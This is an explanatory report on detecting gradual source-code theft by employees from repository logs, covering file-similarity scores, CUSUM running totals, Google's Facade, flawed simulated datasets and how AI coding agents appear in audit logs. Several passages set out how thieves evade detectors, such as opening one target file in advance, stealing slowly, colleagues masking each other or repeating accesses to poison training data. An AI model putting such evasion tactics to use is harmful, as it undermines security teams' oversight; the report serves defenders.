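| notes.md | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| tiles.py | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| loss.py | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the equality score, the tree scores rate graph.py, which is in the same folder as cost.py, as more normal than loss.py, which is in a different part of the company's code. The plain tree formula is too harsh on shallow files. It gives notes.md a score of 0.50, while a file ten levels deep would score 0.10, even though both are one step from the shared folder. The log version reduces this gap from a factor of five to about two.

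Shared users can connect files that are far apart in the tree, such as a program and its documentation. If eight people have used cost.py, six have used loss.py and four have used both, ten people have used at least one. The score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60, whereas the tree scores are all 1.

These formulas need a log that names individual files, such as Perforce's optional audit log. Git platforms log only the repository, so a defender has to compare whole repositories. GitLab customers can nest groups, which lets a defender measure the distance between repositories in the resulting tree. A GitHub organization is a flat list in which every repository is equally far from every other, so only equality and user overlap are useful. Splunk's *Monitoring use of Git repositories* recommends looking for a person's first access to a repository, which amounts to the equality score, and comparing people with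 their peers.

### Combining the scores

An engineer's history may contain hundreds of files, so each new file gets hundreds of scores. Gates and colleagues tried reducing these to one score by taking the minimum, the average, or the average of the *k* lowest scores, with *k* = 10.

The choice matters most when a thief knows about the detector and prepares for it. Suppose an engineer has a history of 20 files, all under "planner", and intends to steal 600 files from "vision/training". The lowest common ancestor formula gives each of the 600 a score of 1 against every file in the history. If the engineer opens just one of them a month in advance, that file joins the history, and the other 599 each score 0.33 against it.

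The last column of the next table describes an honest engineer with varied work, whose 20 files are spread evenly over five separate parts of the code. This engineer opens a new file in a folder that contains four of those 20 files.

| Method | Theft, no preparation | Theft, one file opened in advance | Honest engineer with varied work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average of the 10 lowest | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
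| Average of all | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

A single planted file defeats the minimum, because the minimum uses only the closest match. The same file accounts for only one of the 21 terms in the average. To bring the average down to 0.50, the thief would have to open 60 of the files in advance, three times as many as in their genuine history. A thief with a more realistic history of 600 files would have to open 1,800. Opening that many files in advance is itself unusual, and a defender might notice it.

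This resistance also raises the honest engineer's scores. Four-fifths of their history is unrelated to their current work, so an ordinary new file scores 0.87, not far below the prepared theft. People who fix bugs across the company or review other teams' code would look suspicious all the time. In the experiment, averaging over the whole history was poor at separating the files people accessed from the rest of the repository. The minimum combined with the log formula was one of the two best methods, and most of the later tests used it.

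The detector then needs one number per person. If a person accesses *M* different files in a period, with scores *s₁* to *s_M*, the two simplest choices are:

```
sum score     = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M
average score = sum score ÷ M
```

Suppose an engineer reads 600 files a month. Half are in the engineer's history and score 0, and the other half score 0.50 on average. The table uses the minimum and shows how stealing 600 more files would change each number.

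| Month | Sum score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 150 | 0.25 |
| With the theft, no preparation | 750 | 0.63 |
| With the theft, one file opened in advance | 350 | 0.29 |

After the preparation, the average score hardly moves, but the sum is still more than double its normal value because every new file adds to it. But the sum also rises whenever somebody has a lot of work. Gates and colleagues warn that a person may make ten or even a hundred times as many accesses in one period as in the next.

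### What the experiment found

The logs came from a large organization that used an older version control system called CMVC. They covered about 2,000 people, 512,000 files and 133,000 folders. The researchers used only the entries for reading files and divided the year into twelve periods, presumably months. They used one period for the initial history, ten for training and the last for testing. In the test period the average person accessed about 600 different files, roughly 300 of them for the first time.

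The researchers had almost no reliable records of real thefts, so they simulated some. They picked a folder at random and added everything beneath it to one person's accesses in the final period. They used 24 such folders, which contained between about 500 and 12,000 files.

They modelled two kinds of thief. An "impetuous" attacker has no time to prepare, like an employee who has just learned they are about to lose their job. A "patient" attacker knows about the detector and has opened some of the target files in an earlier period. Opening a single file in advance was nearly as effective as most of the more elaborate preparations they tried.

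The simplest measures in the comparison counted the different files a person accessed and the files they had never accessed before. The most elaborate one measured how far a person had moved from their usual relation to everybody else. It scored the person's current files against the history of each of the 2,000 people, then compared the pattern of scores with the same person's pattern in earlier periods. The researchers call the difference the mean distance. They also multiplied it by the number of new files, so that unusual behaviour would count for more when it involved a lot of code.

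| Files added | Folders tested | Best measure against the impetuous attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 | 10 | Average score |
| 1,000–2,500 | 12 | New files × mean distance |
| Over 5,000 | 2 | New files × mean distance |

The patient attacker's preparation weakened the measures based only on a person's own history, though it affected the sum less than the average. The mean distance remained effective because a thief can plant files in their own history but not in their colleagues'. For thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, multiplying the mean distance by the number of new files caught about 80% of the patient attacker's thefts at a false positive rate of 2.5%. Counting new files caught as many only at a false positive rate of almost 5%.

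Among 2,000 people, the lower rate would flag about 50 innocent people in each period, and the higher rate nearly 100. Gates and colleagues accept that even 2.5% may be too high for some organizations. But if the periods were months, 50 people would mean two or three investigations per working day, which a large company could probably handle. Counting new files also did surprisingly well for such a simple measure. A company without a research team could start with that count, although the researchers point out that it benefits from programmers' habit of returning to the same files. It would be a weaker signal for something like medical records, where most accesses are to files the person has never opened.

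Neither attacker collects code gradually. The patient attacker prepares in advance but still takes everything in a single period, and the smallest theft in the test is nearly as large as everything the average person reads in that period. Choosing folders at random also makes the thefts easier to catch, because most of the folders will be far from the person's own work. An engineer who steals their own team's code would score close to zero.

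Linwei Ding collected about 25 documents a week at Google, or about 110 a month. If Google's engineers open new files at the same rate as the people in this experiment, that is about a third of the normal monthly number of new files. Since the documents related to his work, their scores would probably also have been low.

Software of this kind reached the market soon afterwards. Global Security Mag's *Perforce and Interset Deliver* (2015) announced a product that scored the risk of each interaction with code stored in Perforce. The vendors said early customers had used it to catch departing employees trying to steal source code, but a few successes reported by the vendors themselves can't establish a detection rate.

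### How the history absorbs a slow theft

If a detector keeps updating an engineer's history, gradual theft becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the engineer with a normal sum score of 150 takes 50 files a month from a single unfamiliar folder. In the first month, each file scores 1, so the theft adds 50 to the sum. By the second month, those 50 files are part of the history and the minimum score for the remaining files in the folder falls to 0.33, so the theft adds only about 17. After a year, the engineer has taken 600 files, and only the first month looked at all unusual.

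The defender can prevent this by comparing each month with an older period, such as one that ended a year ago. All 600 files then remain unfamiliar for as long as the theft lasts. But an engineer who moved to another team eight months ago will look suspicious every month until the comparison period includes work on the new team. The company also needs logs from well before the theft began.

The detector's results also depend on its window, the length of time over which it adds up activity. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) trained a neural network on normal behaviour and tested windows from 12 to 96 hours. They used simulated logs published by the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon, which describe the logins, emails, web visits, files and devices of about 2,000 people, 99 of them malicious, but contain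 no repository events. The table gives the best result for each window on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that the detector finds more attacks with fewer false alarms.

| Window | Short attacks | Long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 24 hours | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 32 hours | 0.55 | Not reported |
| 48 hours | Not reported | 0.88 |
| 96 hours | Not reported | 0.91 |

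Short attacks stood out most clearly in one-day windows, and long attacks in the longest windows. The poor result at 32 hours suggests that windows should cover whole days, since that length combines one full day with an arbitrary part of the next. Adding more activity from innocent people lowered the result for short attacks at 24 hours from 0.75 to 0.57 but barely changed the result for long attacks.

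The scores are somewhat inflated because Beadles and Cain tuned part of their method on the test data. Attacks are also unusually easy to detect in CERT's simulated logs. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to simulate the staff of three 20-person organizations, including a technology company. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT's.

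The longest window that Beadles and Cain tested was only four days. Their results support using longer windows to detect longer thefts, but the improvement may not continue to six months, because an innocent engineer's work also changes a great deal in that time. A company can run several windows at once, such as a day, a month and a year. Each adds false alarms, so each needs a somewhat higher limit than it would on its own.

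Beadles and Cain also combined daily scores over six days. Using only the two most suspicious days gave better results than using three (0.84 against 0.77), because the attacks were concentrated in very few days. This approach would be wrong for gradual collection, where no day stands out and the detector has to add up many slightly unusual days or weeks.

### Three hundred repositories in six months

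A running total does this. The best-known version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

```
S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − b)
alarm when S(t) > h
```

Here *x(t)* is the number of repositories an engineer clones for the first time in week *t*, *b* is a weekly allowance for normal work, and *h* is the threshold. The total *S* grows in weeks when the engineer exceeds the allowance and shrinks in the others. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that would hide a later theft.

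Two hypothetical engineers each normally clone two new repositories a week. One is stealing code and clones an extra 12 every week for 25 weeks, or 300 extra in all. The other changes teams in week 13, clones 40 new repositories that week, 20 the next and 8 the week after, and then goes back to two. The allowance is five.

| End of week | Repositories stolen so far | Thief's running total | New repositories for the team changer that week | Team changer's running total |
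|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 72 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | 108 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 156 | 117 | 40 | 35 |
| 14 | 168 | 126 | 20 | 50 |
| 15 | 180 | 135 | 8 | 53 |
| 25 | 300 | 225 | 2 | 23 |

A daily alert at 25 would never go off for the thief, who clones 14 new repositories a week, or about three a day. It would go off for the team changer if they cloned most of their 40 on the first morning. The running totals separate the two much better, because the thief's total keeps climbing while the team changer's soon starts to fall.

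With a threshold of 100, the detector catches the thief in week 12, after 144 repositories, and never flags the team changer. With a threshold of 50, it catches the thief in week 6, after 72 repositories, but also falsely flags the team changer in week 15.

The lower threshold is probably worth it. If 150 engineers change teams each year and each sets off an alarm, an analyst gets about three of these alarms a week and can check them against the company's record of transfers. At 15 minutes per alarm, this takes 45 minutes a week, and the lower threshold stops the thief 72 repositories earlier. The analyst should still look at which repositories the person cloned, because a thief who really did change teams can use the transfer as an excuse.

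A company can choose the allowance and the threshold by replaying old logs and adjusting both values until the number of false alarms is acceptable. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of attacks on water networks, describes tuning CUSUM on historical data in this way. Old repository logs may contain an undiscovered theft, so the company should investigate the highest totals before treating them as normal.

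CUSUM also never raises an alarm for an engineer whose weekly count stays at or below the allowance. An engineer who takes three extra repositories a week clones five new ones, exactly the allowance, so the running total stays at zero. In two years they would collect 312 extra repositories. With an allowance of three and a threshold of 50, CUSUM would flag them after 26 weeks, when they had stolen 78. But it would also flag every honest engineer whose work regularly requires cloning five new repositories a week.

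A count of every repository a person has ever cloned has no such minimum speed, but it reflects how long they have worked at the company more than whether they are stealing. An honest engineer who clones two new repositories a week will have cloned more than 500 after five years.

### The share of a sensitive system

A better long-term measure is how much of one valuable system a person has collected:

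```
share = repositories of the system the person has ever copied
        ÷ repositories in the system
```

To calculate it, the company first has to list the repositories that make up a usable copy of the system. Suppose its AI training system consists of 40 repositories, and it raises an alarm when anyone outside a short list of approved people reaches half of them. The engineer who changes teams needs 14 of the 40 (35%) for the new job and doesn't set off the alarm. If the thief's 300 repositories include 36 of the 40, spread evenly over the 25 weeks, the thief reaches half in week 14. CUSUM would have caught this thief sooner at either threshold.

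By contrast, a thief who wants only the training system and takes 12 of its repositories a week passes half in the second week, when the running total is only 18, and has all 40 in the fourth. The share is therefore better for detecting a thief who knows what is valuable, while the running total is better for detecting one who takes everything. It makes sense for a company to calculate both, since they use the same stored log.

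The share should count fetches and zip downloads as well as clones, since a fetch may be the only trace of an old copy. The company also has to update the list whenever someone splits or renames a repository. The measure doesn't work for a system kept in a single repository, because one clone takes the share from zero to 100%.

Theft by people who work on the whole system is harder to detect. They legitimately have all 40 repositories, so neither the share nor the running total will rise when they decide to steal them. By xAI's account, Xuechen Li was in a similar position. A company can limit how many people have this access and monitor their machines for data leaving the company, but their activity in the repository log will look normal.

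Comparing engineers with their colleagues could help detect some of the remaining cases, and Kantchelian and colleagues developed that idea much further in Google's Facade. The comparison can't help much if everyone on the team has the same 40 repositories.

### Newer tests use simulated companies

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of gradual collection on real code access logs in 2025 or 2026. The experiment by Gates and colleagues is still the most relevant evidence, although it is twelve years old and its thieves took everything at once. Two benchmarks from 2026 include repository theft, but both use simulated logs and test whether AI models can investigate them.

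*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates 51 days at a small company. Only 106 of the 2,904 records relate to the three employees who pose a threat. One of them, a malicious insider, clones an unusually large number of repositories, copies files in bulk and sends company data to a personal email address. All ten models tested identified this person as a threat, but none received credit for citing the cloning as evidence. The scoring accepted only the exact label for each behaviour, so some models may have noticed the cloning and described it in other words. The models had enough other evidence to reach the right verdict, but they would not have had it if the insider had only cloned code.

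OrgForge-IT also shows how short windows can separate the steps of a slow theft. The insider copies files on one day, compresses them on another and moves the archive to a cloud folder on a third. The models first process the logs seven days at a time and flag anyone with at least two warning signs. If the three steps fall in different windows, each can look like an isolated event. All ten models reconstructed the whole sequence, but only after they had flagged the employee for other behaviour and received that person's full history.

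*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a much larger simulated company, with more than 300 employees and 600,000 events. In one scenario, someone uses a developer's credentials to clone several private repositories in a single session. The agents found 56% to 83% of the events in the theft, depending on their design. They found only 50% to 66% when a resigning employee downloaded company files over several days. Their averages across all 74 scenarios ranged from 89% to 97%.

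Amouyal and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that no single event was malicious on its own. Every action used valid credentials and permitted access, so the agents had to judge whether the amount, the time or the choice of repositories was unusual for that person, which they did not do reliably. They also missed much of the later activity in attacks that lasted for weeks. The main results come from agents running GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better. But each investigation in LEGION starts with an alert that names a suspect or a suspicious event, and a thief who collects a few repositories a week may never trigger one.

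## Judging an access by the engineer's role and colleagues

An engineer who changes teams looks suspicious when a detector relies on their own history, because almost everything they open is new to them, but their new colleagues have been opening the same files for months. Google's Facade accounts for this by scoring each access on who else uses the file and how closely they work with the person who opened it.

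Google has run Facade since 2018. Kantchelian and colleagues report that in its first weeks it detected several malicious events that nobody had suspected, including early reconnaissance for an attack. They do not describe these events further, so the best public evidence is a test in which Google employees acted as thieves.

### Describing a file and a person

Facade describes a file by the people who have used it before, weighted by how often each person used it. If Amara has opened a document six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This works even for a file created yesterday, as long as at least one person has already opened it. Facade ignores what the file contains and whether the person viewed, ran or shared it.

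Facade describes a person mainly by their colleagues, whom it finds in four kinds of company record.

| Record | Who counts most |
|---|---|
| Meetings | People who share many small meetings with the person; private meetings don't count |
| Code reviews | People who often review the person's code, or whose code the person reviews, especially recently |
| Management | People with the same manager; those who share only the manager's manager get half the weight |
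| Cost centre (the part of the business that the person's costs belong to) | Everyone in it, equally |

The description also includes the person's type of job and roughly how long they have worked at Google. Google updates it daily, so an engineer who changes teams gets a new set of colleagues once the staff records change. This should prevent many of the false alarms that team changes cause in a detector based on personal history. The method also works for new employees, who have no history of their own.

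### From two descriptions to a score

A neural network converts the description of the person into a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. A second network does the same for the file. Facade covers documents, database tables, and requests to internal websites and services, with a separate network for each type. Training adjusts the networks so that people's vectors are close to those of the resources they would normally use.

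The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors. Both have a length of 1 and contain no negative numbers, so the score always falls between 0 and 1:

```
score = 1 − (p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + … + p_d × r_d)
```

Here *p* is the person's vector, *r* is the resource's vector and *d* is the number of coordinates. Suppose *d* is 2 and an engineer who works on route planning is at (1, 0). A planning document at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.04. A testing tool that several teams share might be at (0.6, 0.8) and would score 0.40. A chip design at (0, 1) would score 1.

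### Training without examples of theft

Google has too few known thefts to train a network on, and the next thief may behave differently from the last one. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train Facade on ordinary accesses and on false ones made by pairing people with files that others opened. If Alice opened file A and Bob opened file B, the false pairs are Alice with B and Bob with A. The networks learn to give real pairs low scores and false pairs high ones. Training uses ten false pairs for every real one.

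Most false pairs are not thefts, and some would be perfectly normal. The method still works because of how often each pair turns up. A real pair turns up as often as that kind of person actually opens that file. A false pair turns up as often as chance would produce it, given how active that kind of person is and how popular the file is. The best possible score for a pair depends on the ratio between these two frequencies, which statisticians call lift:

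```
lift = P(file and person) ÷ (P(file) × P(person))
     = P(file | person) ÷ P(file)
```

*P(file)* is the file's share of all accesses in the company, and *P(file | person)* is its share of accesses by people with this role and these colleagues. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that an ideal network trained this way would rank accesses by lift, with the lowest lift getting the highest score. A real network with limited data can only approximate this ranking. The table gives invented examples.

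| Access | Share of all accesses | Share among similar people | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer opens the staff handbook | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| A chip designer opens a chip plan | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 |
| A tester opens their team's obscure test results | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |
| A search engineer opens the chip plan | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The test results are the rarest file in the table, but the tester's access to them is the least suspicious because the few people who open them have jobs like the tester's. The search engineer's access is the most suspicious. A rule that flags rarely used files would get both cases wrong. Having an unusual job doesn't by itself give a person high scores.

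The training data can also contain undiscovered thefts, which Facade would learn to treat as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding copies of their simulated attacks to the training data. With up to four copies of each attack, Facade could still find attack events when analysts checked one event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, analysts had to check one in 10,000, and with 256 copies, Facade did worse than chance. A thief who repeats the same access for months could therefore weaken the detector, though the first access would still score highly.

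The network may also learn a shortcut instead of what makes an access suspicious. If the description of a web request includes something that identifies the sender, such as a login cookie, the network can detect false pairs just by matching cookies to people. A company that adapted Facade to repository logs would probably have to leave out the token's fingerprint, because it also identifies the sender.

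### Filtering events and grouping them by person

Even accurate scores produce too many alerts at Google's scale, so Facade takes two more steps. First, it discards a high-scoring event if another person with similar colleagues has recently done something similar. Ten people on one team who all open an unfamiliar project in the same week probably have a business reason. In the test, this filter reduced the false positive rate for web and service requests by a factor of more than 20. It reduced the rate for database tables by a factor of almost two and made no noticeable difference for documents.

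The filter can miss thieves who work together. The version Google tested removed an event if even one similar colleague had accessed the same material, so two teammates stealing it could hide each other's activity. This is a realistic worry because several people sometimes leave together for the same rival, as they did at Waymo.

Facade also gives each person a total score for the previous seven days. It sorts the person's remaining events into clusters of similar ones, takes the highest score from each cluster and adds these up. Suppose one engineer loads 40 pages of an unfamiliar internal site, each with a score of 0.6, while another opens four unrelated sensitive resources, each with a score of 0.8. If the 40 pages fall into one cluster and the four resources into separate clusters, the first engineer's total is 0.6 and the second's is 3.2.

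| Engineer | Plain sum | Sum over clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pages of one site | 24 | 0.6 |
| Four unrelated resources | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The plain sum ranks the first engineer far higher, though that engineer may only have browsed for a few minutes. The sum over clusters ranks the second engineer higher, which is probably right.

For source code, though, the clusters would hide some thefts. If an engineer copied 300 similar repositories from one project, those repositories could count for little more than one, so a company would still need a download limit. The seven-day period also does little to catch gradual collection, because someone who takes one unusual repository a week never builds up a total. But working slowly doesn't lower the score of each access, so a single access far outside the thief's area could still stand out.

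### The test with fifteen employees

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to spend two weeks searching, under supervision, for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. Most were software engineers, and all had an interest in security. Each chose one of four targets, with up to four people per target, and they could work together. Google gave them goals but no list of files to find. For AI research, the goals included unpublished papers, source code and model weights.

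The volunteers used their ordinary credentials and wrote a report afterwards. Investigators used the reports to identify 980 attack events in Facade's data.

| Type of event | AI research | Hardware product | Security research | Media sharing platform | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and service requests | 260 | 176 | 123 | 127 | 686 |
| Documents | 60 | 123 | 54 | 21 | 258 |
| Database tables | 5 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 36 |
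| All types | 325 | 307 | 180 | 168 | 980 |

Facade had to find these events among everything else done by Google's more than 100,000 employees. The networks had trained on a year of data that ended 90 days before the test. Kantchelian and colleagues measured how many of the highest-scoring events analysts would have to check. They assumed that an analyst who checks an attack event always recognizes it, which is generous. The daily numbers in the next table follow from their figure of about 10 billion events a year.

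| What analysts check | Checks a day | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 events in a million | About 80 | The highest-scoring attack event |
| 1 event in 100,000 | About 270 | 4 of the 980 events, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 1 event in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and at least one event for three of the four targets |
| The 10 highest-ranked people | 10 | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

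Google's published false positive rates come from this table. The "0.0003%" for single events is the 3 in a million in the first row, and the "below 0.01%" for attackers is ten people a day out of more than 100,000. Both rates are very low, but at the second, 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers went undetected. Over two weeks, analysts would have investigated about 140 people to find three or four attackers.

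Missing most of the events matters less than missing the people, because one detected event can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. Many of the low-scoring events were also harmless in themselves, such as looking up an employee in the company directory. The grouping by person was worthwhile, since ranking people by their highest, average or total score needed a budget orders of magnitude larger for similar results.

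At these low rates, Facade networks whose training data ended a year before the test performed about as well as newer ones, even though Google often reorganizes its teams. A company could probably retrain only once or twice a year, provided it keeps its staff records up to date.

### What the test means for source code

The volunteers were told to look outside their own work, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files directly related to their job, and that Google relies on other defences for such cases. Linwei Ding had a work reason to open the material he took from Google. Facade would also give low scores to both of the engineers who clone the same eleven team repositories, one for a new laptop and one for a rival.

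The test also didn't include clones. Facade's three types of resource are documents, tables, and web or service requests. Some of the 260 requests in the AI research attacks may have been for code that volunteers read in a browser, but the counts don't separate these from other requests. Without the filter, Facade also did worst on web and service requests, perhaps because it's hard to tell from a site's name what the person was looking at.

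Facade filters out two kinds of event before they reach the networks. It drops accesses to any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day, because such resources are considered of little security interest. A large company's monorepo could easily exceed that number, although it may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Facade also drops the first recorded access to any resource, because there are no earlier users to compare with. This hardly matters for a new repository, since the first person to clone it is usually its creator. But an abandoned project that nobody has opened since logging began would also look new, so Facade would drop the first access to it even if that access were a theft.

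Google told the volunteers not to take any data out of the company. The test therefore covers the search for sensitive material but not its removal, the step through which Google and xAI caught their employees. A real thief might have triggered other alarms while removing data, but would also have more reason to be careful than a volunteer whose employer has approved the attack.

Adapting Facade to repositories looks fairly easy. To cover a new type of resource, it needs a log of who accessed what and when, and a GitHub clone event contains all three. The company would also need months of stored events, and it could get code reviews from the same platform. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, and it is unclear how well the method would work with a small company's data.

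Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo announced an open-source version of Facade in their 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*. Kantchelian and colleagues confirmed in the newest paper, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, that the release covers the code for the networks and for building the descriptions. Google has not released the trained networks, the data or its log collection software. The trained networks would be of little use elsewhere because they work with the usernames of Google employees. Anyone who adopts the code has to train it on their own logs and test it themselves.

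### Base rates and alert budgets

A false positive rate means little unless the defender knows how many innocent cases it applies to and how many malicious ones there are (the base rate). A rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 false alerts a day when applied to ten million events a day, but two when applied once a day to each of 2,000 engineers. The table shows other rates for the same 2,000 engineers, assuming 250 working days a year.

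| False positive rate, per engineer per day | False alerts a day | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 |
| 0.01% | One every five days | 50 |

Suppose one engineer a year steals code and the detector always catches them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one alert in 5,001 is real, and at 0.01% it is one in 51. If the detector catches only a quarter of thieves, roughly what Facade caught, then at the lower rate it finds one every four years and raises 200 false alerts in that time. That is about one false alert a week, which a security team can handle. But each one means investigating an innocent colleague, so the team should begin with checks that don't involve questioning the person.

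Defenders also have to compare rates over the same period. Gates and colleagues reported a rate of 2.5% over a whole period of logs, presumably a month. That is about 0.12% per person per working day, about 12 times worse than Facade's 0.01%. Without this conversion, it would look 250 times worse.

A smaller company can manage with a cruder detector because it can investigate a larger share of its staff with the same effort. Ten investigations a day cover about 0.01% of Google's staff, but 0.5% of the engineers at a company that has 2,000. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. When the company grew tenfold and the budget stayed at ten false positives a day, the share of attacks the detectors found fell by half.

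An AI model could screen alerts first so that the same budget covers more of them, but it may dismiss real attacks. In Canale's experiments, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it read, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. A safer arrangement sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when its confidence was very high. It found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. Gemini 4 caused none of the misses there, but it caused four in three new simulations.

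Canale's detectors found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of other types. Facade avoids part of this problem because it doesn't train on attacks.

### Why results on the CERT dataset transfer poorly

Many papers on detectors report much better results than Facade's, and many of those results come from CERT's simulated logs. A typical example is *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system of AI agents that investigates logs. On one version of the CERT data, the system found 95.8% of the malicious cases with a false positive rate of 3.7%, the lowest of the methods compared. If that were the daily rate for 2,000 engineers, it would mean 74 false alerts a day.

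Song and colleagues report that 94% of alerts were correct, but this result looks better than it is because they removed most of the innocent samples. That version of the data contains 32.8 million innocent log entries and 7,316 malicious ones, and they cut the innocent samples to fewer than 20,000 to help the networks they compared learn from the few malicious ones. If the same error rates held across the full data, there would be about 1.2 million false alerts and 7,000 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be correct.

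The simulated employees are also too predictable. CERT's designers generated innocent activity by random sampling from fixed probabilities, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real staff behave far more variably. A detector can learn the simulation's few normal patterns and flag everything else, but at a real company that would include product launches, reorganizations and people helping another team. The data also lacks much of what software engineers do. According to Flynt, it contains no pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review), work tickets or team chat.

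Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate how realistic samples of log entries were, from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, partly because its emails are nearly meaningless strings of words. The logs from Chimera, their own simulation with AI agents, averaged 4.20, close to the 4.25 for logs of real students in a security competition.

They then trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on Chimera's logs. The table compares the F1 scores.

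| Detector | F1 on CERT | F1 on Chimera's three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Graph network | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DS-IID | 0.96 | 0.46 to 0.47 |

The first three detectors got the same score because they flagged everything. They found every attack, but only 30% of their flags were correct, which was the share of attacks in the test data. DS-IID, the best of the four on CERT, did hardly better and also missed more than a quarter of the attacks. The experiment shows that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of CERT, but not how they would do at a real company, because Chimera is also a small simulation.

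On CERT, Canale found that simple detectors of new or unusual behaviour caught 89% of the insiders, with 291 false positives a day. Combining weak signals into one risk score per person reduced false positives to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day and still caught almost half of the insiders. Canale then tested the same methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a simulated attack by a security team. The simple detectors raised 32,000 alerts a day, mostly because employees constantly log in to machines they have not used before. With false positives limited to 100 a day, only one alert from any method pointed to the attack.

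The Los Alamos records contain logins but nothing about users' jobs, teams or managers, so the detectors couldn't distinguish first-time logins that made sense from those that didn't. A repository log used alone has the same weakness. Much of Facade's advantage probably comes from its records of meetings, code reviews and managers, which a company has to connect to its repository log.

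## Telling engineers apart from build systems and AI agents

Facade describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. A build server has none of these, yet programs do much of the copying that a repository log records. *GitFarm* (Dwivedi, Hacholli and Bettigole, 2026) reports that automated systems and developer services at Uber run Git commands millions of times a day. Each system used to keep its own full copy of the code, even if it only needed to read a few files. One service, which looks up who owns each folder, ran on six machines, and each machine updated its copies of six very large repositories every 15 minutes. If each update took one fetch per repository, this service alone made about 3,500 fetches a day.

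AI coding agents add to this traffic, and they often work under an engineer's name.

### Whose name appears in the log

An agent on an engineer's laptop normally uses the Git credentials it finds there, so the platform logs its activity under the engineer's name. The program name in the log may not distinguish the agent from the engineer either, because both may use the ordinary Git program. Agents that run on the platform's own machines usually have a separate identity.

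| Program | Account the log names | Person behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Script or AI agent on a laptop | The engineer | The same account, so the log can't separate them |
| Server with a GitLab deploy key | The key's name | Not recorded |
| Installed app | Normally the app's bot account | Often not recorded |
| Copilot agent on GitHub's servers | Copilot | In a separate field |
| Agent on GitLab's build machines | The agent's service account, under rules GitLab began introducing in August 2026 | In extra fields |
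| Scheduled agent on GitLab | A dedicated service account | None |

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes log fields that mark an account as an AI agent, name the person who started the agent, and identify the session. An investigator can use the session field to list the logged events from a single session. Clone and fetch events lack the agent marker, so the fields are more useful for tracking what an agent writes, such as a pull request, than what it copies.

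GitLab's audit events used to name the person who started an agent. According to GitLab's *[FF] composite_identity_audit_event_attribution*, the company began gradually changing this for customers on 6 August 2026, so records from the changeover are mixed. An analyst who compares July with September could see an engineer's activity fall sharply and a new account appear, although nobody had changed how they work.

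Other parts of GitLab attribute agents' actions differently. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform* describes agents that ran Git commands with a person's authority, so the activity feed named that person as the author of the agent's commits. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that a pull request an agent opens belongs to the person who started the agent, which stops people from writing a change through an agent and then approving it themselves. A company should run a trial session with each agent it allows and check what every log shows.

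### How much agents write and read

Most published figures count what agents write.

| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft | 17% (March 2026) | Over 40%, or 110 million (September 2026) |
| Pull requests with an agent as co-author, in 1 million critical open-source repositories | 2% (October 2025) | 10% (May 2026) |
| GitHub projects with any trace of a coding agent | 15–19% (October 2025) | 22–29% (early 2026) |

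The first row is GitHub's own count, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and the second is from AI World (2026). The third combines *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) with *Agentic Much?* (2026), which examined 128,018 projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), a follow-up on newer projects, found more than twice the adoption rate and strong signs that its method still missed some adoption.

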